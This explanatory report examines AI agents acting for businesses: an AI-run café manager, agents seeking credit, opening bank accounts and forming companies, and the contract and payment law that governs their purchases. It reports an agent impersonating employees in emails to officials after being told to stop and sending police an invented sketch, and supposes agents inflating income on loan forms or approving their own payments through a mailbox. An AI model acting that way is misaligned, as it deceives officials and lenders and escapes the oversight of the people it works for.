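The law on apparent authority treats the company and the two employees differently. Andon Labs had put Mona in charge of the café's paperwork and given it the ability to send email, so an official could reasonably take its messages as coming from the company. The employees had done nothing to suggest that Mona could write in their names, and working for the company that runs an agent does not by itself suggest this, but they could still have to explain emails they had not written.

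The second email also shows how weak an instruction can be as a control. The instruction may have dropped out of the context window, as old orders did, or it may have concerned only the first colleague and the agent took it literally. Andon Labs could have guarded against both by having the mail system add a fixed line to every message saying that an AI agent had written it. Mona could still have typed a colleague's name, but the official would have seen the contradiction.

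Both emails date from when Mona ran on Gemini, so they are not evidence of how it behaves on GPT 5.5. A fixed line in the mail system would still be a sensible precaution with any model.

### What the authorities have said

Swedish authorities have said little publicly about the café. The police's only known response was to return the sketch, as they might with any applicant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying at a business conference that the café had passed an examination by Swedish labour protection authorities. Petersson had an interest in the result. Even if he is right, a labour inspection probably would not have covered a street sketch or emails to another office. It would have been more relevant to Mona's habit of messaging the baristas outside working hours, which AP describes as unacceptable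 in Swedish workplaces.

There seems to be no 2026 guidance from a tax agency, licensing office or company registry specifically on filings by AI agents. Rules written for human filers have to be used instead, and some of them are becoming stricter about identity. In the United Kingdom, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 requires company directors to verify their identity for Companies House, the company registry, and provides for identity checks on individuals who deliver documents to it. An agent could still prepare a company's annual filing under these rules, but a verified person would have to take responsibility for the submission. Parliament was concerned with fraud and false company records, and the effect on agents is incidental.

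### Whose time an experiment may use

Willison finds the anecdotes about eggs and napkins amusing, but he objects when the agent's mistakes take time from people who have not agreed to take part, such as the suppliers who had to correct orders and the police who had to deal with the sketch. He does not think it is ethical to run experiments that affect real-world systems in this way. He compares the café with AI Village, another experiment with AI agents, which infuriated the programmer Rob Pike in 2025 by sending him an unsolicited thank-you email. The police sketch feels much worse to Willison than that email. He wants experimenters to keep a human in the loop for "outbound actions that affect other people".

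Andon Labs had explained its reasons for running the café the day before Willison wrote. According to PYMNTS, the company describes the café as a controlled environment, not a commercial venture. The café is meant to show how agents fail before they operate without oversight. In a Euronews interview quoted by Dagens PS, Hanna Petersson says the company wants to test AI employers before they become a reality and see which ethical questions arise.

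This has some merit. A simulation would probably not have revealed that a police service accepts applications without identifying a person, because its builder would have had to know that already. Human applicants also send in poor sketches, and offices have routines for returning them. One returned application is a small burden.

But "controlled" describes the café better than its correspondence with officials. The baristas had contracts and wages, and they knew that their manager was an AI. The officials did not choose to take part, and the licensing department received a false name. An Andon Labs employee lived nearby to help with the cash register and technical problems, but she rarely came because Mona was supposed to manage without her. The company's monitoring must have detected the first impersonation, because the company told the agent to stop. But the email had already been sent,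 and the order did not prevent a second impersonation.

Suppliers can also protect themselves better than public offices can. A wholesaler can charge for late changes or drop a troublesome customer, but the police have to process the application, and other applicants wait while they do. Drawing a sketch by hand takes time, which limits how many bad ones people send, whereas an agent can produce another in seconds. A single café makes no difference to the queue, but thousands of businesses with similar agents could lengthen it.

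Andon Labs could have learned most of what it wanted without sending the mistakes. The invented sketch was just as instructive before the police received it. An employee could have recorded the failure and held the application until someone measured the pavement. The company would have learned less about how officials react, and it would have been testing an agent whose mistakes a person could catch. It could have made up part of that loss by asking the police beforehand to cooperate.

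Taken literally, though, Willison's rule is too broad. Nearly everything a café manager does affects other people, even the daily bread order, so a person who approved every message would in effect be managing the café. That person would have much less to check if the rule covered only messages to public offices and statements of fact that somebody will rely on, because a small café sends few of those. With the seating permit, a barista who could step outside and look at the street was better placed than the agent to check the facts.

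## Bank accounts and loans applied for by agents

A bank has to find out who its customer is, and an AI agent has no identity documents. People were involved in all three cases from the spring of 2026 in which agents seemed to get past this obstacle, although the publicity often left their role unclear. Luna, the manager of the San Francisco shop, applied for a line of credit. Meow, a financial technology company in the same city, let its customers' agents open business bank accounts and, from May, form the companies that would hold them. An agent called Manfred reportedly obtained a US tax number and an insured account through a company.

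### Luna asks for credit

With a line of credit, a lender agrees to lend up to a fixed limit, and the borrower can draw and repay money as needed. bzh.life cites Andon Labs as its source for the news that Luna applied for credit. The claim that no human approved the application has weaker support, because it comes from Blockchain News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store*, which relays the newsletter The Rundown AI. It is unclear which lender received the application, how much Luna asked for and whether it got any credit.

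The claim is believable if it means only that nobody at Andon Labs checked the application before Luna sent it. According to the same account, Luna spent $700 on prints of its own AI-generated art. But Andon Labs would have been the borrower, just as it is the party to the shop's other contracts.

An application does not create a debt, but this one could have let Luna exceed its $100,000 budget. An agent that can borrow can lose more than its principal gave it. With a $50,000 credit line, Luna could have spent $150,000, and Andon Labs would have owed the lender $50,000. Lenders also tend to ask new businesses for a forecast, and the forecast here might have relied on Luna's early prediction of a profit, which the founders doubted.

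### What the human does at Meow

Meow runs the software, while Grasshopper Bank, a federally insured bank, provides the accounts. Meow's April 2026 launch announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, included know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the identity checks that a bank must make, among the tasks an agent could complete. The press accepted this claim without question. Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* said that banks had always wanted a human to sign and that this lock "just came off".

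Meow's chief executive, Brandon Arvanaghi, described the procedure more exactly twelve days after the launch. Arvanaghi (2026), in *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent*, takes the reader through it with Anthropic's Claude as the agent:

1. The owner asks the agent to open an account, gives it an email address and pastes in a six-digit code that Meow has sent there.
2. She supplies the letter with the company's tax number, the articles of incorporation and a photo ID for everyone who may sign. The agent takes the details from these documents and fills in the application.
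3. The agent asks for the role and the percentage share of each large owner.
4. The owner opens Meow's legal agreements in her browser and accepts them.
5. She proves her identity to Plaid, a verification company, which may ask for a photo of her ID or a selfie.
6. The agent submits the application. The account is typically ready within 48 hours.

The agent has done nearly all the typing, but the owner has supplied the evidence, accepted the contract and shown her face. When Archetype, an investment firm with a stake in Meow, tried the service, the tester's agent worked alone until the verification step, which a human had to sign off (*Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, 2026). The firm adds that the legal account holder is still the human or the verified company.

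Forming a company through Meow follows the same pattern. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) promises that each agent can run its own limited liability company (LLC), with its own account and card. But an owner must first pass an identity check, and the agent's request to form the LLC must include the check's reference number, according to *Inside the Meow MCP Server* (Crawford, 2026).

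Arvanaghi (2026) explains in *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible* that once the account is open, an agent can by default read the balance and prepare payments for a human to approve. The owner can instead choose full autonomy, which lets the agent pay on its own within limits on amounts and recipients. She may therefore take no part in any payment after proving her identity.

Arvanaghi writes that the AI provider receives only a clearance status and never the licence photo, yet in his tutorial the owner drags her driver's licence into the chat for Claude to read. Crawford gives text message as the default channel for approving payments, but email is also an option. The agent may already have access to the mailbox, because Meow encourages it to fetch the verification code from there. It could therefore approve its own payment unless the approval requires a separate login.

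### Manfred's company

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project by the Ohio developer Justice Conder, announced that its agent, Manfred, had formed a company. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), by the blockchain infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, recounts the claimed steps. Manfred filled in Form SS-4, the application for an Employer Identification Number (EIN), on the IRS website and received the number within seconds. It then opened a federally insured account in the name of an LLC and set up a crypto wallet. Manfred was to begin trading by the end of the month.

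Conder said that, to his company's knowledge, this was the first time an agent had formed its own corporation. A post in Manfred's name said that it needed no permission to exist. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the whole sequence of events as a claim, which is sensible because the account comes from ClawBank.

Form SS-4 casts doubt on the idea of a company without humans. Except for government bodies, the applicant must name a "responsible party", an individual who ultimately owns or controls the organization, and give that person's own taxpayer number. The IRS does not accept a nominee, someone who lends a name but has no real control. Whoever signs the form does so under penalties of perjury. According to BlockEden.xyz, either ClawBank named Conder or another human as the responsible party, and Manfred did not officially control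 the company, or the form contained a statement that the IRS would consider false. The first is much more likely, and it is compatible with ClawBank's own statement that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required".

A bank would have asked for a person too. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* claims that Conder signed as guarantor for the LLC but gives no source. The evidence indicates that Manfred probably completed the forms and that somebody's name and tax number were on them.

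### Was Armstrong wrong?

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote on March 9, 2026 that agents "can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet" (quoted in Asianet Newsable). According to FinTech Weekly (2026), his reason was that agents cannot satisfy know-your-customer (KYC) requirements, whereas anyone can create a wallet from a private key (a secret number that controls the funds) without identifying themselves. Coinbase had launched wallets for agents the month before, so Armstrong had a commercial interest in the claim.

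Meow and Manfred don't contradict him on the law, because neither agent became a bank's customer. But they weaken the commercial conclusion that agents need crypto because banks are closed to them. An agent can use an ordinary account if its owner will spend a few minutes on an identity check. A crypto wallet only delays that check, because an agent that needs to convert crypto into dollars to pay a landlord will usually need an exchange such as Coinbase, and regulated exchanges have to identify their customers.

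### What the bank has to know

When a company applies for an account, US rules require the bank to look at the company and then at the people behind it:

1. The company's identity. The bank collects its name, address and taxpayer number, and verifies that it exists, for example from its articles of incorporation.
2. The owners. The bank identifies every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent, and verifies who they are. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* gives the example of three founders with 40, 35 and 25 percent, all of whom the bank has to check.
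3. A person in control. The bank also identifies one individual with significant responsibility for managing the company, such as a chief executive or managing member. This applies even if nobody owns as much as 25 percent.

An agent can gather all of this information, but it cannot be any of the individuals in the second and third steps, who need a date of birth, a home address and a document that the bank can verify. The check establishes only that these people exist and how they are connected with the company. The bank may generally rely on what the company tells it about its owners unless it has reason for doubt. The check does not show that the owner has read the agent's instructions or will look at the account again.

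Regulators have relaxed some of the rules, which has caused confusion. In March 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that administers the Corporate Transparency Act, exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the government. BlockEden.xyz suggests that Manfred's company would have to report them, which was the plan before the exemption. A bank's duty to check who owns a company comes from a separate rule, which the exemption did not change. In June 2025 regulators allowed banks to obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer. In February 2026 the bureau stopped requiring banks to repeat the ownership check each time a company opens another account.

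The last change does little for an owner who wants a separate company for every agent, because each company is a new customer and would have to go through its own ownership check. The IRS would also slow her down, since it issues no more than one EIN per responsible party per day.

### Why another company does not help

Suppose the potter does not want to appear on the application, so her agent forms company A, and then company B to own company A. The bank must still identify the individual who ultimately owns both. Meow's *Understanding Beneficial Ownership* explains that, for a subsidiary, the owners of the parent company have to verify their identities. If the shares are spread so widely that nobody counts as an owner, the chief executive or another person in control has to do so instead.

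Company law may allow agents to do more than banking law does. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, recall a 2023 argument that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an agent from running a company with no human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs the company that leads the project. They propose an "artificial intelligence company" that an agent would manage day to day and that could own property and be sued in its own name. The company would still have one member, a person or another entity, with a duty to provide it with enough capital. Even if a state recognized such companies, it could not excuse banks from federal identity rules.

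A company gives creditors a separate party to sue and protects the owner's private savings from the company's debts. The potter can therefore use one to reduce what she stands to lose from an agent's mistakes, but that protection also gives a lender a reason to want more than her passport.

Many banks are also wary of what happens after the identity check. Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (June 2026) reported two industry leaders' view that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. By October, according to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026), US banks were exploring controlled forms of access but blocking outside agents from customer accounts, even when customers had shared their login details. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*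 (2026) describes one form of controlled access, a business account from Ant International that agents can use within set permissions.

### What a lender wants beyond identity

Because a lender hands over its own money, it needs more from a customer than a bank that opens an account and holds the customer's money. The lender wants to know that the potter exists, but it also wants true information about her income and debts, and a borrower who has a duty to repay.

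In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to influence a loan from a federally insured bank is a crime punishable by up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the borrower had mentioned a first loan of $110,000 but not the two that followed. The Supreme Court held that the statute covers false statements but not merely misleading ones, though other fraud laws may cover those.

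The word "knowingly" is hard to apply when an agent fills in the form. Suppose the potter earned $31,000 last year and the agent enters $81,000, because it misread a bank statement or because the higher figure gave a better chance of approval. The potter submits the application without reading it. The lender has received a false statement, but the software cannot commit a crime and the potter did not know the figure was wrong. A court may treat her as knowing if she suspected the truth and deliberately avoided it, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. A lender can make this situation less likely by asking her to confirm the main figures herself. It can also check them against tax returns and bank records, which are better evidence than anyone's statement.

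The lender must also be sure that the loan binds the company. It may ask for a resolution from the owners authorising the loan and naming the person who will sign. An agent's email address would be a poor substitute, particularly if the principal later denies having allowed the agent to borrow.

### A $50,000 line for a company with $5,000

A lender to a small company often wants a personal guarantee, which is an individual's promise to pay the debt if the company does not. The US Small Business Administration, which backs loans made by private lenders, generally requires one from everyone who owns at least 20 percent of the borrower. In most states a guarantee must be in writing and signed. The lender has good reason to get the potter's own signature, because otherwise it might have to argue in court about whether her software had signed without her knowledge.

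Suppose the potter's company has $5,000 of assets and a $50,000 credit line. Her agent draws the whole $50,000 and spends it on a shop that fails, leaving the company with its original $5,000. The table leaves out legal costs and other creditors. In the middle column, the potter has only $20,000 in savings that the lender can reach.

| | No guarantee | Guarantee, $20,000 of savings | Guarantee, ample savings |
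|---|---|---|---|
| Lender recovers from the company | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Lender recovers from the potter | $0 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| Lender's loss of principal | $45,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Potter's loss, including the company's assets | $5,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Interest rate at which the lender breaks even | 15.6% | 11.1% | 5.6% |

The interest rates assume that one borrower in ten defaults in this way, that the others repay in full after a year, and that the lender pays 5 percent for the money it lends. The lender therefore needs to get back an average of $52,500 on each $50,000 loan. If *r* is the interest rate and *R* is the amount recovered after a default, the lender breaks even when 0.9 × $50,000 × (1 + *r*) + 0.1 × *R* = $52,500. In this example, a solid guarantee lowers the break-even interest rate by ten percentage points.

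The guarantee also gives the potter a reason to watch the agent. Suppose the agent can put the $50,000 into a trade with a 40 percent chance of doubling the money and a 60 percent chance of losing it all. On average the trade loses $10,000, but without a guarantee the potter has only the company's $5,000 at stake. If the trade succeeds, she repays the loan and owns a company worth $55,000. Her average result is 0.4 × $55,000, or $22,000, compared with $5,000 if the agent does nothing. The lender bears an average loss of $27,000. With a guarantee and ample savings, she would have to pay the lender $45,000 herself after a failure. Her average result would then be minus $5,000, so she would want the agent to avoid the trade.

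That incentive works only on someone who can influence the agent. A relative who guarantees the loan as a favour risks the same money but may have no access to the agent's settings. Without that access, the relative could not prevent the loss but would still have to pay the lender for it.

### A loan signed with an agent's key

The start-up Bank of Bots says it has issued the world's first loan to an AI agent, according to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*. The agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money as USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in a wallet it controlled. It was also to manage the repayments. Its human operator had completed a know-your-customer (KYC) identity check but took no part in the signing.

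A cryptographic signature shows that whoever had the key signed the document, but it does not make the agent a borrower. If the agent stops paying, the lender can seek repayment only from the operator or the company behind it, and must show that one of them agreed to be bound. A passport scan from a KYC check does not prove that the passport holder promised to repay a loan. The contract between Bank of Bots and the operator might settle who must repay, and would be more useful to the lender than the agent's key.

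Bank of Bots relies partly on a different kind of security, a credit score for each agent based on its payment record, the range of parties it trades with and the age of its account. An operator who wants more credit has a reason to repay, and cannot simply replace a defaulting agent with a new one, because the new one would start with no history. This may be enough for small loans, but it will not deter a borrower who plans to disappear with a large one.

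### When software makes the refusal

Many lenders use statistical models to score applicants, and some let the model decide. Banks are automating identity checks too. PYMNTS's *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* describes a Swiss bank that is testing how much of the work agents can do before a human makes the final decision. So the potter's agent may send its application to another piece of software.

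American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it does not require a human to make or review the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender must generally tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "Too little collateral" may be specific enough, but "your score was too low" is not. Small businesses have much the same protection as consumers, but a company with revenue above $1 million usually has to ask for the reasons in writing.

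The notice will often arrive in the mailbox the agent reads. A good agent would tell the potter that the company needs more capital. A less scrupulous one might learn which figure to change and try the next lender, and could repeat this forty times in an afternoon. Because the reasons in a notice help dishonest applicants as well as honest ones, lenders need independent evidence of income, especially when applications take little effort to produce.

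Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a contract can justify automation even when a human could have made the decision.

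In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, the agency could have avoided Article 22, and the lender might have been unable to explain how the score was calculated.

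In the second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* of February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data, which a complicated formula would not provide. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome could be enough. If the credit agency invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

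These rights belong to individuals. Article 22 does not apply if an agent seeks credit for a limited company and the lender's model rejects the application on the basis of the company's accounts. It does protect a sole trader. Arguably, it also protects an owner who offers a personal guarantee if the lender turns the company down because of her personal credit score, so she may be able to have a human review the decision. Her agent could write the objection, since the right concerns only who reviews the decision.

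For consumer loans, a revised EU directive that applies from November 20, 2026 spells out a right to human intervention whenever a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means. The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them, and lenders that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it. The act does not require a person to approve each loan. Its duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027.

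People are therefore more involved when a lender approves a loan than when it refuses one. If the lender approves a loan to the potter's company, she usually has to appear, prove her identity and perhaps sign a guarantee. A refusal can be handled entirely between two programs, and in the United States the matter may end there. In that case, the only people who made decisions are the manager who set the lender's threshold, perhaps a year earlier, and the potter, who told her agent to find some money.

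## Purchases: when an agent's order binds the buyer

A lender to a small company may want the owner's own signature, but an airline will sell a seat to almost anyone who completes the booking and pays. Suppose the potter asks her agent for a Friday flight for under $400. The agent buys a non-refundable $380 ticket for Saturday. She learns of the purchase from the airline's confirmation email.

She would probably have a binding contract with the airline. Whether her bank must refund the money is a separate legal question, and she would probably lose on that too.

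### An order that no human saw

Under the E-SIGN Act, the US federal law on electronic signatures passed in 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" was involved in making it. The act's definition, reproduced by OpenJurist, covers a program that initiates an action or responds to records "without review or action by an individual" at the time. Both the potter's agent and the airline's booking system fit this definition.

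The word "solely" means that the act removes only one objection to the contract. A court could still refuse to enforce it for another reason, such as the buyer being a child. The rule also applies only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a vendor of web agents, points out that the act doesn't specify what makes an action attributable.

State law mostly determines when an agent's order binds the buyer. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any manner. Under the drafters' comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and its user is responsible for the results. The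 airline can point to the potter's name, her card and her request for a flight as evidence that the order was her act.

The West Virginia Legislature's version of section 14, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The airline therefore doesn't have to show that the potter saw the word "Saturday". Her instruction about Friday was a private limit, like her limit on the shop's rent, and the airline had no way to know of it.

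The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but in their comments they anticipated autonomous software and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A court could treat a language model differently from a vending machine, but it would need a reason to make the airline bear the loss from the buyer's choice of software.

### An exception for human error

The act does give individuals one way out. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, a person dealing with another party's electronic agent may avoid the effect of "an error made by the individual". The uniform act attaches several conditions:

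- The seller's system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- The buyer notifies the seller promptly after learning of the error.
- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroys it if the seller asks her to.
- She has not used it or benefited from it.

If the potter had typed the wrong date herself, on a website that charged her card without showing a summary, she could probably cancel. The seller could not remove this right in its terms.

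Her agent's mistake is harder to fit into the rule, because software is not an individual. She could argue that if the agent is her tool when it places the order, its error should count as hers. That argument is reasonable, but the order would probably still bind her, because most airline websites show the date and price before the final click. This gives an opportunity to correct the error, even if only software reads the page.

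### Unexpected acts in the UN model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and has published it with a guide to its provisions (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only where a country enacts it, but it deals more directly than the American statutes with systems whose output is hard to predict.

| Article | Operative words | Applied to the ticket |
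|---|---|---|
| 5, recognition | A contract stays valid though "no natural person reviewed or intervened" | The potter cannot escape merely because she did not see the order |
| 7(2), attribution | An action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose" | The order is hers, unless she and the airline agreed on another procedure |
| 7(3), attribution | No denial "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected" | The wrong day does not make it somebody else's order |
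| 8, unexpected acts (optional) | The other party may not rely on an act the user "could not reasonably have expected" | This helps her only if the airline also knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it |

The guide lists factors for deciding who used a system, including who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three point mainly to the potter, although another company runs the software. The model law leaves any claim she has against that company to other law.

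Article 8 is her best chance, though a country may leave it out. The first of its two conditions concerns what she could reasonably have expected, not what she did expect. She would argue that nobody who asks for a Friday ticket expects a Saturday one. The airline might answer that AI agents are known to make such mistakes. Even if she wins that argument, she must meet the second condition by showing that the airline knew, or should have known, that she did not expect a Saturday ticket. An ordinary booking gives no sign of this, since many people fly on Saturdays.

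The result could change if two agents had discussed the trip first. Suppose hers wrote that she had to arrive on Friday, and the airline's agent offered a Saturday seat without mentioning the change. The airline would then have her requirement in its own records. A conversation between agents can reveal more about what the buyer wants than a booking form, which may help her in a dispute. (A false statement by the airline's agent, as in the case of Air Canada's chatbot, raises a further question about the seller's liability.)

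### When a mistake undoes a contract

The older law of mistake leads to much the same result. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant the same price per piece. The earlier negotiations had all used prices per piece, so the buyer must have realised that the offer was wrong, and the court refused to enforce it. The seller would have had a much weaker case if the buyer had no reason to suspect an error.

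American law is slightly more generous. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law, a party who was mistaken about a basic assumption can void the contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. This applies only if the mistaken party did not bear the risk of the mistake. Enforcing the sale of a $380 ticket is unlikely to be unconscionable, and a court might well find that someone who lets software buy without checking accepts the risk.

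When both sides use software, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. The programs could not know anything, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the software up to the time of the trades. It found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and B2C2 won.

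The programs in that case were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so a programmer could in principle foresee their behaviour. Nobody who trained the potter's language model had a Saturday flight in mind, so a court would learn little about her purchase from what the programmers knew. The airline's knowledge is easier to assess. It has no reason to suspect a mistake in one ordinary ticket, though it might have had one if her agent had booked the same passenger on two overlapping flights.

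### Terms that only the agent saw

The potter might accept that she bought a ticket but object that nobody told her it was non-refundable. Section 14 allows agents to form a contract whose terms no individual has reviewed, but leaves the contract's content to ordinary law. American courts generally ask whether a website gave reasonable notice of its terms and whether the user did something to accept them.

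Courts may refuse to enforce terms, such as an arbitration clause, if the site fails to draw attention to them. Troutman (2021), a law firm, describes a case in which a court found sufficient notice of the terms because the user had to click a button stating that they agreed. Courts have generally rejected the complaint that terms were too hard to read on a phone screen.

These tests assume a human reader. Judges consider a link's size, colour and position on the page, but an agent that reads the page's underlying text may find a pale grey link as easily as a large red one. A seller could therefore argue that the notice was perfect. The buyer could reply that she never received notice because only the software did. Because an AI agent is not an agent in law, the rule that a human agent's knowledge counts as the principal's does not automatically apply.

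*Register.com v. Verio* (2004) gives sellers some support. A federal appeals court held Verio to the terms of a database that its automated software queried every day. But people at Verio knew the terms, so the case is weaker authority for a first purchase by someone whose agent never mentioned the terms to them.

The potter would probably have to accept the refund restriction if the airline displayed it beside the fare, because it is a common term and she chose to let software buy the ticket. She could more easily challenge an unusual term, such as an automatic subscription, that appeared in a long document. She can make the problem less likely by telling the agent to report any refund restriction before it pays.

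In the EU, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers, whether or not they have read them. An online seller must also make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges that ordering obliges them to pay, usually through a clearly labelled button. It is unsettled whether the consumer has acknowledged this when an agent presses the button. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) reports that the European Law Institute, a body of lawyers and academics, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. The paper itself is a working draft for contracts between businesses, and the institute has yet to approve it.

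Rights to cancel can matter more than any of these arguments. EU consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason. This right covers shoes but not passenger transport. For bookings made at least a week before departure, US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours. If the potter booked that early with an airline that offers cancellation, she can correct the mistake without a legal argument, provided she reads the confirmation email in time.

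### What the potter signs when she pays

The contract determines whether the potter owes the airline $380. The bank has to decide only whether she authorised the payment. Several companies want to answer that question with a mandate, a recorded and usually digitally signed statement of what a principal has allowed an agent to do.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two linked mandates. The checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay.

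If the potter is present when the agent buys the ticket, the process works like this:

1. The agent puts together the booking, and the airline signs a digital record of it, including the price.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to what AP2 calls a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.
3. The potter sees the booking on that screen. She confirms it, for example with a fingerprint, which creates the signatures on both mandates.
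4. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, a code that stands in for her card number.
5. The airline compares the checkout mandate with its own record and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this booking.
6. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

A hash, a short code calculated from the booking record, links the two mandates to the booking. If anyone changes the date or the price, the hash no longer matches the record.

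Meow handles approvals by email, so an agent with access to the mailbox might approve its own payment. AP2 addresses this with a trusted surface, where the agent can prepare the text but ordinary software has to show it to the potter and collect her consent.

If she wants to leave the agent to it, she signs *open* mandates in advance:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants, and she approves a set of limits on the trusted surface.
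2. Her signature covers those limits and the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use the mandates. They should expire as soon as the task allows. The examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last an hour.
3. The agent finds a flight and signs *closed* mandates for that particular booking with its own key.
4. The airline checks the booking against her limits on what the agent may buy. The payment companies check the amount and recipient against her limits on what it may pay.

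For the flight, the potter could set a maximum of 39,999 cents and name the airlines she would accept. The documentation defines a limit for the date of payment but none for the date of travel. A mandate with only the price and airline limits would therefore allow the Saturday ticket, and every automatic check would succeed.

She could still have blocked the Saturday booking by listing only Friday flights in the checkout mandate, which can specify the exact items the agent may buy. Such a list is easier to write for shoes, which have fixed product numbers, than for airline seats, whose prices and availability keep changing. AP2 also lets developers define new limits, so a travel company could add one for departure dates. A seller that is unsure it can meet the request can make the user return and confirm.

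| | Potter present | Potter absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she signs | This booking and its payment | Limits on bookings and payments |
| Who signs the final booking | The potter | The agent |
| What the airline can later prove | She approved a Saturday flight | She approved limits that this flight met |
| What the payment companies can later prove | She approved $380 to this airline | She approved limits that the payment met |

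Even when the potter is present, the evidence of her consent can be weak. In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs, instead of the potter signing with her own key. The signature then shows only that the company vouched for her consent, so the airline has to trust the company's process.

AP2 treats an agent run by a language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do the checks. But one safeguard against buying two tickets relies on the agent itself, which may not present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one failed. Because the agent could break this rule, the payment companies would be wise to keep their own count of the mandates it presents.

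The protocol also doesn't specify how banks should resolve disputes. The airline and the payment companies can produce their mandates and receipts, but the word "Friday" may appear only in the potter's conversation with her agent. She should keep a copy of that conversation, because it is the best evidence that the agent didn't follow her instruction.

### A card-network scheme

Visa starts from the card. Its scheme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, which it announced in April 2025, works broadly as follows:

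1. The potter adds her card to an agent service and proves that it is hers. Visa replaces the card number with a token for that agent.
2. She approves a payment instruction, such as a spending limit, with a passkey, a login method that uses her phone's fingerprint or face check. If she is present, the instruction can cover the purchase in front of her. If she will be away, it sets limits for later.
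3. When the agent is ready to buy, it requests payment credentials, and Visa can compare the request with her instruction.
4. The airline receives a card payment, which the bank that issued the card approves or declines.

The bank can later show that the potter enrolled the card, approved an instruction and allowed this agent to use the token. The airline can show an approved payment and its own booking record. Neither can show that she wanted to travel on Saturday unless she approved that date.

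Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent sign its visit to a seller's website, so that the seller can distinguish it from an unknown bot. The signature identifies the agent but is not evidence of the buyer's wishes. It also does not settle whether a seller may refuse all agents, which is the issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

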